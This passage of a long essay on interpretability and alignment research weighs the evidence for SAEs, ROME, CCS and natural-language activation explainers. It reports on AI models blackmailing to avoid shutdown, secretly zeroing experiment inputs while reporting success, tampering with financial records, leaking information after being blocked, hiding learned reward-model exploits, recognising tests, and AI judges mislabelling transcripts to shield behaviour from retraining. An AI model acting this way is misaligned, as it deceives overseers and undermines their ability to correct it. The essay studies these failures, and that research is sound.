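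The claim that SAEs don't find the true features is stronger, and whether it holds depends on the SAE. TopK SAEs found nearly all the true features in one simulation, and the SAEs of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found all of them when L0 was right. For real models, the missing information about harmful intent and the disagreement between seeds suggest that current SAEs miss a good deal, but nobody can say how much.

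SAEs can be useful, as OpenAI showed when it controlled GPT-4o's misalignment through the toxic persona feature. That result doesn't depend on the reconstruction score, and it would still be useful if the feature turned out to be a blend of several others.

However, a blend or an incomplete dictionary can be dangerous for someone who wants to show that a model does *not* represent something. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a feature for deceiving users, and that an SAE would have an entry for it 8% of the time if it existed and never otherwise. If the developer searches the dictionary and finds no such entry, the probability falls only to

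$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.92}{0.5 \times 0.92 + 0.5} \approx 0.48$$

With TopK's 43%, it would fall to 36%. Both figures are probably too optimistic for a rare feature, because the SAEs in the simulation recovered mostly common ones.

### Goodfire's challenge to superposition

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the problem SAEs are meant to solve may hardly exist. He returned to InceptionV1, whose confusing neurons had helped persuade him and the field that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

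He now blames the confusion mostly on flaws in the network's architecture and on weak tools. When he trained a network of the same size on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If the networks used superposition, the smaller ones should combine unrelated things in the same neuron to save space. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars where a larger one had several for different kinds.

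Cammarata also reconsidered the circuit that he and Chris Olah had presented as an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons recombined the pieces to recover the car feature, but he now says that nothing in the network does. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He thinks most remaining cases come from neurons extending their role step by step. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its triggers look arbitrary if you see only the end of training. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. He warns that this figure depends on the choice of thresholds.

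Goodfire followed this with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In another Qwen model, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers on each pass, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, compared with random text. This is limited evidence, because the test resembles the interpretability test on which nearly random SAEs scored 0.87. There is better evidence in the finding that simulating a neuron's activity from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

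The replies have been mixed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. DeepMind's Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly.

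*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits Goodfire's account. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person couldn't follow an explanation that mentions 286,000 neurons for every token, even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

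Research from Anthropic's fellows programme further supports Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. It adds "John" in both cases, which links two subjects that seem unrelated. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

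Part of the disagreement may come from treating polysemantic neurons and superposition as the same thing. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, a network could represent its features in perfectly perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons, so the neurons would be polysemantic without any superposition. Cammarata could therefore be right about what went wrong in InceptionV1 without having shown that superposition never occurs.

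It also matters where in the model one looks. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons inside the layers. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even perfectly identified features would have to share the residual stream's limited dimensions. Goodfire's evidence is mostly about neurons, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested work on the residual stream. The strongest parts of Goodfire's case therefore don't settle whether there is a real problem for those SAEs to solve, but they do make the model's own neurons another baseline for SAE researchers to beat.

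### Whether a model has true features at all

In a simulation, the true features are the ones the experimenter put in, but it is less clear what "true features" means in a real model. It could mean the directions that later parts of the network respond to, the concepts a person would recognise, or the parts that give the shortest accurate description, and these may differ. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear to them whether a set of "true concepts" exists.

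In the dog example, I stipulated that $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the true features, but a network trained on data where "dog" never appears without "animal" might treat $f_1+f_2$ as a single unit. We can't determine from the data alone which description is right. A researcher could add $f_2$ alone to the network's state and see whether later layers respond to it as "dog", which is the kind of intervention Woodward's account of explanation calls for.

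Even then, the answer may depend on how much of the direction the researcher adds. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that steered towards their own tasks separately but towards an unrelated task when added together. On the simple picture behind SAEs, adding more of a direction should give more of the same feature, and adding two directions should give both features. Hewitt's results show that a direction needn't have one fixed meaning for the model. But he trained his vectors to break these rules, so the results don't show how often directions break them naturally, and he agrees that linear probes and steering often work well.

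A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by making a narrower claim. Suppose they find an SAE entry that is active on dangerous requests and want to claim that it helps explain the chatbot's refusals. They can predict, then test, how strengthening and weakening the entry changes refusals, including on kinds of request they didn't use to find it. They can also train a nearly random SAE of the same size, choose its best entry in the same way, and repeat the experiment with that entry and with the best single neuron. If the original entry predicts refusals clearly better than both, the developer has evidence that training the SAE found something the chatbot uses. If it doesn't, the entry may still be a good detector of dangerous requests, but the SAE's accurate reconstruction is no reason to call the entry the chatbot's concept of harm.

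## Checking whether a method works for the reason its authors gave

Researchers who introduce a method usually say why it works, and others rely on that explanation when they apply the method to something new. Two well-known methods from 2022, one for changing the facts a language model has learned and one for reading what it knows, worked on their original tests, but later experiments gave evidence against the explanations. It is similarly uncertain whether tools that translate a model's internal activity into English work for the reasons given, and Anthropic already uses such tools to audit models before release.

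### Editing facts at their apparent location

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues wanted to know where a model stores a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which processes each token separately.

Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers save its internal states. In the second, they add random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. In the third, they add the noise but put back one saved state $h$, at one token and one layer. If $P_*$ is the probability with the noise, the effect of that state is

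$$P_{*,\,h\ \text{restored}}[\text{Seattle}] - P_*[\text{Seattle}]$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP contributions at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts and recall them when the model reaches the end of the name.

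They tested this by editing the model. Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix $W$ in one MLP as a memory that turns a key, representing the subject, into a value, representing what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they compute its key $k_*$, search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and replace $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that}\quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

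Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the vector $\Lambda$ makes the second equation hold. This change disturbs the other stored pairs less than any other change that satisfies that equation.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new, false answer more likely than the true one every time, and did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the true answer remained more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. No other method tested did well on all three measures. Edits also generalised best, on average, in the middle layers that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had an understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

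Causal tracing places different facts in different layers. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, editing layer 6 should work better for a fact stored near layer 6 than for one stored near layer 18. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, slightly negative where it should have been positive. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

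ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

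Tracing and editing results match when averaged over many facts, but not for individual facts. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in others. They still think tracing reveals where a model carries information about a fact, but that may not be the best place to edit it. Tracing also pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME does work better on average.

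Researchers have kept using the method. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) notes that ROME and its successors still rely on causal tracing to locate facts, and it repeated the tracing on a two-layer model before deciding which layer to edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, which is not a transformer, and measured how well edits worked at each layer. Given what Hase and colleagues found, measuring edits is the safer way to choose a layer. Anyone who edits a fact can check the result directly, so losing the explanation matters little to them. It would matter more if someone edited the layer where tracing locates a dangerous fact and took that as evidence that the fact was gone.

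### Finding true answers without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model knows even when it says something false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions, one answered "Yes" and one "No". It records the internal state for each and subtracts the average state of each group, to remove the difference between ending in "Yes" and ending in "No". It then trains a linear probe that turns the two states into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that each version is true. Over $n$ questions, the loss is

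$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\,p_i^-\}^2\Big)$$

Neither term of the loss uses the right answers. The first penalizes the probe when its two probabilities don't add up to 1, since exactly one version is true. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

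Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They explained that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

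Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them. Let $h$ be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and take a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. Its loss on any question is

$$\big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0$$

No probe can achieve a lower loss than this one, even though it contains no information about cats. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected loss, shows that any probe can be turned into one that has the same loss and sorts the questions in any way you like. But the theorems don't show that a linear probe can express all these features, or that training would find them.

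Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and tested 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values. The extra word should not affect a method that finds truth. But accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

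A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. Even so, they would not have been detecting the truth about the review. In another experiment, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes gave her answer for companies and the right one for other topics, while two simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

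The rival explanation is that CCS finds whatever difference is most prominent once the difference between the "Yes" and "No" endings is removed. In the original datasets, that was often whether the answer was right. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation without using consistency, makes similar predictions to CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's calculation, based on the original results, that PCA is about 97–98% as effective as CCS. Burns and colleagues had noticed that PCA often worked too, and saw this as a sign that truth is prominent in models.

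*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) presents a different normalisation meant to repair the approach, but acknowledges that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter consistency conditions would be enough, because a capable model can represent what other people believe, and those beliefs can be consistent too. The failure matters more here than it did for ROME because researchers hoped to use CCS on questions whose answers nobody can check. Good scores on questions with known answers support that use only if the explanation of why CCS works is right.

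### Translating internal states into English

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's internal states as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted the states at placeholder tokens in a prompt with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text just before or after the states. The examples have known answers, so the oracle's output can be marked right or wrong.

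Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbaliser turns an internal state $h$ into a description $z$, and a reconstructor tries to recover $h$ from $z$ alone. The loss is the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\big]$$

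Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser (AV) more likely to write descriptions that the reconstructor (AR) can use to rebuild the original state accurately. The score is explained variance, as for a sparse autoencoder, but with English in place of the dictionary. Before this stage, both models train on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each state. That brings explained variance to 0.3–0.4, and the full training raises it to 0.6–0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers came to write garbled text while reconstruction improved, so a good score doesn't require readable English.

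### Why a useful description can be false

A false statement can help the reconstructor. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentions. The name was wrong, but it still indicated to the reconstructor that the subject was Korean history.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. A judge who saw only the description picked the real continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. Yet 76–93% of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. In three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude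 NLAs. A claim without support in the text could still be true of the model, which may represent things the text doesn't mention, but no one can tell from the reconstruction score when that is so.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used an NLA's own reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions better fitted a state. The NLA's description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, about one and a half standard errors above chance. This second test used only 35 cases, all from one NLA, and treated the NLA's own description as true, which is generous given what Lek and colleagues found. Still, it shows how a description can identify a state perfectly while its individual claims remain doubtful.

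The tool may also be reading the text instead of the model. A state carries much information about the preceding words, so a verbaliser could recover them and infer what any reader would. If the text looks like a test, for example, the verbaliser could report that the model suspects one. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this problem, known as text inversion, makes oracles hard to evaluate.

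### Planted secrets and hidden goals

Researchers can rule out text inversion by planting information that the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. They also trained models on facts about invented people, then gave the oracle only the states from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". It got about 14% of the facts right in open models, up from 5% without oracle training, and 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5. So oracles read something beyond the text, but most of their answers on these tests were wrong, and their output rarely indicates when an answer is a guess.

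Hidden-goal auditing games are more demanding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Samuel Marks and others had built for such a game in 2025. The model had been trained on text about a fictional Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then investigated the model and won if it discovered that the model was exploiting biases the model had learned about.

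Agents with an NLA could win without seeing any training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found that the NLA described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. However, the researchers had changed an earlier study's grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, and the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found.

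Another possible explanation for the wins is that the NLA was drawing on its own memory, since it began as a copy of the model under investigation and so had also been trained on the fictional study. One fact against this is that NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, although they often mentioned particular biases. A cleaner test uses a tool built from the original model, before anyone planted the secret, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their oracles. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs reused in this way recovered the secret word for most of the word-game models, but did less well than the best other methods at detecting emergent misalignment.

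Tests with planted secrets can't show whether a tool correctly detects a belief nobody planted, such as a suspicion of being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, NLA descriptions suggested this suspicion in more than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced it. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts more realistic, and suspicion in the descriptions became less common or stayed the same. But a tool that only measured how much the text looked like a test would give the same result. Their steering experiment is better evidence because it changed the model's internal state while keeping the prompt the same, and suspicion in the descriptions rose and fell as expected. They conclude that the measure is good for comparisons but not for determining how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

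It is harder still to explain why a model did something, which an auditor often wants to know. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again. A changed answer meant the square had caused the mistake. A judge then had to work out from the NLA's description whether the square was the cause. Scores rose during the first 100 training steps, but neither further training nor a better NLA design helped after that. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the state the NLA describes may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others in which NLAs were no better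 than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

### Finding a case where the predictions differ

The original results for ROME and CCS fitted both the stated explanation and its rival, as did the fall in the chatbot's harmful replies. Hase and colleagues made progress by looking at individual facts instead of averages, and Farquhar and colleagues by adding a second feature for the probe to find. Both groups needed only a case in which the two explanations predicted different results, not a new theory of how language models work.

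Suppose an NLA describes our chatbot as thinking that a request "would hurt someone" whenever it refuses, and the developer wants to cite this as the reason. When a request is openly dangerous, anyone could write that description just from reading the prompt. The chatbot's refusal to explain how to "kill" a Linux process is a better test, because a sensible reader would know that nobody gets hurt. If the NLA mentions harm to a person here too, it may have picked up a mistake the chatbot is really making.

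The developer can then change "would hurt someone" to "would stop a program" in the description, run both versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the outputs to the chatbot's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6 in a setting where the prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Odd answers were more common after they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description than after a random change of state. They warn that the behaviour was brittle and that the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. If the edit makes the chatbot explain the Linux command, and random changes of the same size don't, the developer has evidence that the description captured something that caused the refusal. If the chatbot still refuses, the developer can't yet give the description as the reason,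 though the edit may have been too weak or in the wrong layer.

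## Finding out why a method works

A single well-chosen case can refute an explanation, but identifying the right explanation usually takes several. A method's developer is best placed to create such cases, because outsiders can rarely retrain a large model with one thing changed.

### A procedure

A developer can look for a mechanism in five steps:

1. List the rival mechanisms, including dull ones, such as a change in the length or tone of the training replies.
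2. Find a result on which the rivals disagree.
3. Write down what each rival predicts before running the experiment.
4. Remove one ingredient of the method at a time and train again, which researchers call ablation.
5. Test the model on situations unlike both the training data and the original evaluation.

Ablation shows that a part of a method matters, but not what it contributes. It can also miss a part that matters. If two stages correct the same mistakes, removing either one changes little, though removing both might ruin the result.

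### Why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests

Anthropic's agentic misalignment evaluation places a model in fictional scenarios where it has a job, such as handling a company's email, and an unethical way to protect itself or its goal. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that it is about to be shut down and that a man named Kyle, who could stop the shutdown, is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes threatened to expose him.

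Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic looked for the cause and changed its training. They considered three hypotheses:

1. The safety training had unintentionally rewarded this kind of behaviour.
2. The behaviour was a side effect of other training, such as the training that builds capabilities.
3. The safety training had a gap. It consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools, so it hadn't taught the model how to behave as an agent. The model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of AIs, probably in part from science fiction.

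They now think the gap is largely responsible. One piece of evidence comes from renaming the AI in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than as "Claude", although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. If the safety training had rewarded the behaviour, we would expect it to be more common under the name most closely tied to that training.

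The researchers also tried to change what the model expected of AIs. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should think and behave. They then gave the model the same ordinary chat training as a comparison model. Misalignment fell significantly, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The gap hypothesis predicts this, but the result is only moderate evidence for it, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

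If the problem was a gap in coverage, broader training should help. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat tasks in which users make harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, and the users' messages stayed the same, but scores on the misalignment tests improved faster, by a small but significant amount.

Finally, alignment improved during reinforcement learning, even in a model without special preparation. Faulty rewards should have made alignment worse, so Kutasov and colleagues count this against both of the other hypotheses. However, they ran the experiment on a smaller, Haiku-class model and used only training tasks that target harmlessness. The result is good evidence that the safety training wasn't rewarding the behaviour, but it hardly tests whether capability training was to blame. A more direct test would be to retrain a Claude 4 model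 without the suspect capability training and see whether blackmail became rarer.

### Refusals and the reasons for them

Anthropic's first remedy was to train on situations like the test. The researchers had Claude generate such scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option. Although every example showed the right behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. (The rate is an average over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.)

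They then generated new replies with an extra instruction, which they deleted before training. The best version of the instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant still refused in every example, but its replies were more likely to discuss its ethics and values. Training on these replies cut the rate to about 3%.

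| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals in situations like the test (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasons in such situations (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasons in such situations (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, without the final rewriting step | 19% |

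The amount of data doesn't explain the drop from 15% to 3%. When the researchers cut some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, the results were similar. The content of the replies must have made the difference, but "reasons" may not accurately describe what changed. In one of the ordinary refusals, an AI that inspects fishing boats dwells on a rival system's dangerous failures before declining to sabotage it. Training on such replies might also teach the model to argue for sabotage, so the better data could work partly by leaving that reasoning out.

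The advice data are more informative because they are so unlike the test. In these conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold and asks whether anyone has fixed the causes of an earlier automated blackout. Three million tokens of such conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like data. A model that only learned to copy refusals from similar situations could not have benefited this way.

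In the last step of producing the advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training. Removing an earlier step, which improved the users' questions, gave a rate of 2%, within the margin of error. So training on conversations about ethical dilemmas does little unless the replies are good.

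Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that the advice works because it "teaches ethical reasoning, not just correct answers". The ablation can't confirm this, because rewriting changes the recommendation, the reasons and the style all at once. A developer could separate their effects by keeping each reply's recommendation and length but replacing the ethical reasons with practical ones. If the advice works because of its ethical reasoning, most of the benefit should disappear.

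### How training on the test can hide misalignment

Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in each of ten kinds of situation, and the evaluation covers only one of them. Training on that kind eliminates the misbehavior there but leaves the other nine unchanged. The evaluation now shows 0%, but the average across all ten has only fallen to 18%, and the developer can no longer use the evaluation to detect the problem.

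Kutasov and colleagues warn that they saw something close to this. Training on refusals in test-like situations lowered the measured rate but didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained on test-like situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the evaluation, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Its good score also depended partly on recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing this recognition raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

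Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. They object to it here because blackmail in the test was a symptom of a broader problem.

### What Anthropic has explained

Kutasov and colleagues have shown that, for these models and tests, the content of the training replies matters far more than how closely they resemble the test. They also have good evidence that a gap in safety training contributed to the blackmail, though they haven't ruled out that capability training contributed too.

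Much of the rest of the explanation is still hypothesis. Training a base model on documents about the constitution, together with positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Documents also taught the constitution better than the same information in chat form. One suggestion is that chat data may teach the model that the assistant makes up answers on the subject, but the researchers say they don't fully understand the difference. They also added about 12,000 stories in which characters show good mental health, for instance by setting boundaries and staying calm. Misalignment fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3, but any stories about kind AIs might have worked as well.

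A model might also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. The models that recalled it best tended to blackmail least, which is evidence against this. But models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues call several of their results surprising, including the small effect of training on refusals, so at least part of the explanation came after the evidence. They acknowledge that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict the methods' behaviour in new settings. Most of their experiments used Sonnet- and Haiku-class models, and they don't believe the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training tasks reward cheating. Judged by the tests of understanding set out earlier, they have built a better variant but can't yet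 reliably predict when it will fail.

### Further failures in 2026

Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment evaluation. In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues published the results of a deliberate search for other failures. They covered 14 models, though not all of them in every experiment:

- Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6
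- OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4
- Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash
- xAI's Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6

In one simulated workplace, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, secretly replaced its inputs with zeros and reported a successful run. It intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in one, and no other model did. In a second, a company founder wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In a third, Claude Opus 4.5 believed its company was publishing a misleading safety result. After the company blocked Opus 4.5's attempts to tell outsiders, the model gave a frightened employee evidence and helped her word a public question.

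The fourth failure is the most useful for finding causes, because the researchers could change one sentence and keep everything else the same. They showed AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The right answer was always no. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.8 that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train such behaviour away, it gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When they said this about transcripts labelled "compliant" instead, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. The stated consequence therefore caused most of the wrong labels. The judges' written reasoning suggested this cause but couldn't have established it.

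The lower error rates of other companies' models (11.1% for GPT-5.5, for example) aren't evidence that those models are more honest judges, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models tend to care about. They also developed the workplace scenarios against particular models, so the rates from those scenarios can't be used to rank models either.

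In the study, the Claude judges reasoned about ethics at length, then misled the people relying on their labels when they could have declined the task. This complicates the idea that ethical reasoning is what a model needs to learn, though the study doesn't show that Anthropic's newer training caused these failures.

### Model spec midtraining as a test of the same ideas

If reasons affect how a model generalises, changing only the reasons should change what it does in new situations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In midtraining, the researchers trained one copy on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents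 that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on those preferences.

The first copy's answers then favored affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the second copy's answers were more pro-American on political questions. Because the fine-tuning was the same, only the documents can explain the difference. This is much clearer evidence than Anthropic has for its advice data.

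The method also worked on agentic misalignment. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations cut the average rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither stage alone came close to these results. Without midtraining, fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning lowered the rate only to 48% and 14%, respectively. But with much more fine-tuning data, Qwen3-32B did about as well without midtraining.

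Li and colleagues then compared explaining rules with adding detail to them. They extended a spec of five rules in two ways. One version explained the values behind each rule, and the other added subrules until it was about as long. Both reduced misalignment, but explanations were better at stopping models from twisting their own rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. So explanations help, but part of their benefit may come from saying more about what the developer wants.

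Other groups have had mixed results. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on similar documents and advice-style chats. The chats helped on all four safety tests, and the documents helped on most of them. Each test differed from the training data in some way. Like Anthropic, the team found that critique and rewriting was the most important stage of producing the data, though it didn't run comprehensive ablations. One ablation tested the suspicion that training on replies that open by validating the user's feelings leads a model to endorse delusions. Filtering out such replies made no difference to the delusion score, but the test was weak because the filtering only reduced the model's own validating openings from 26% to 20%.

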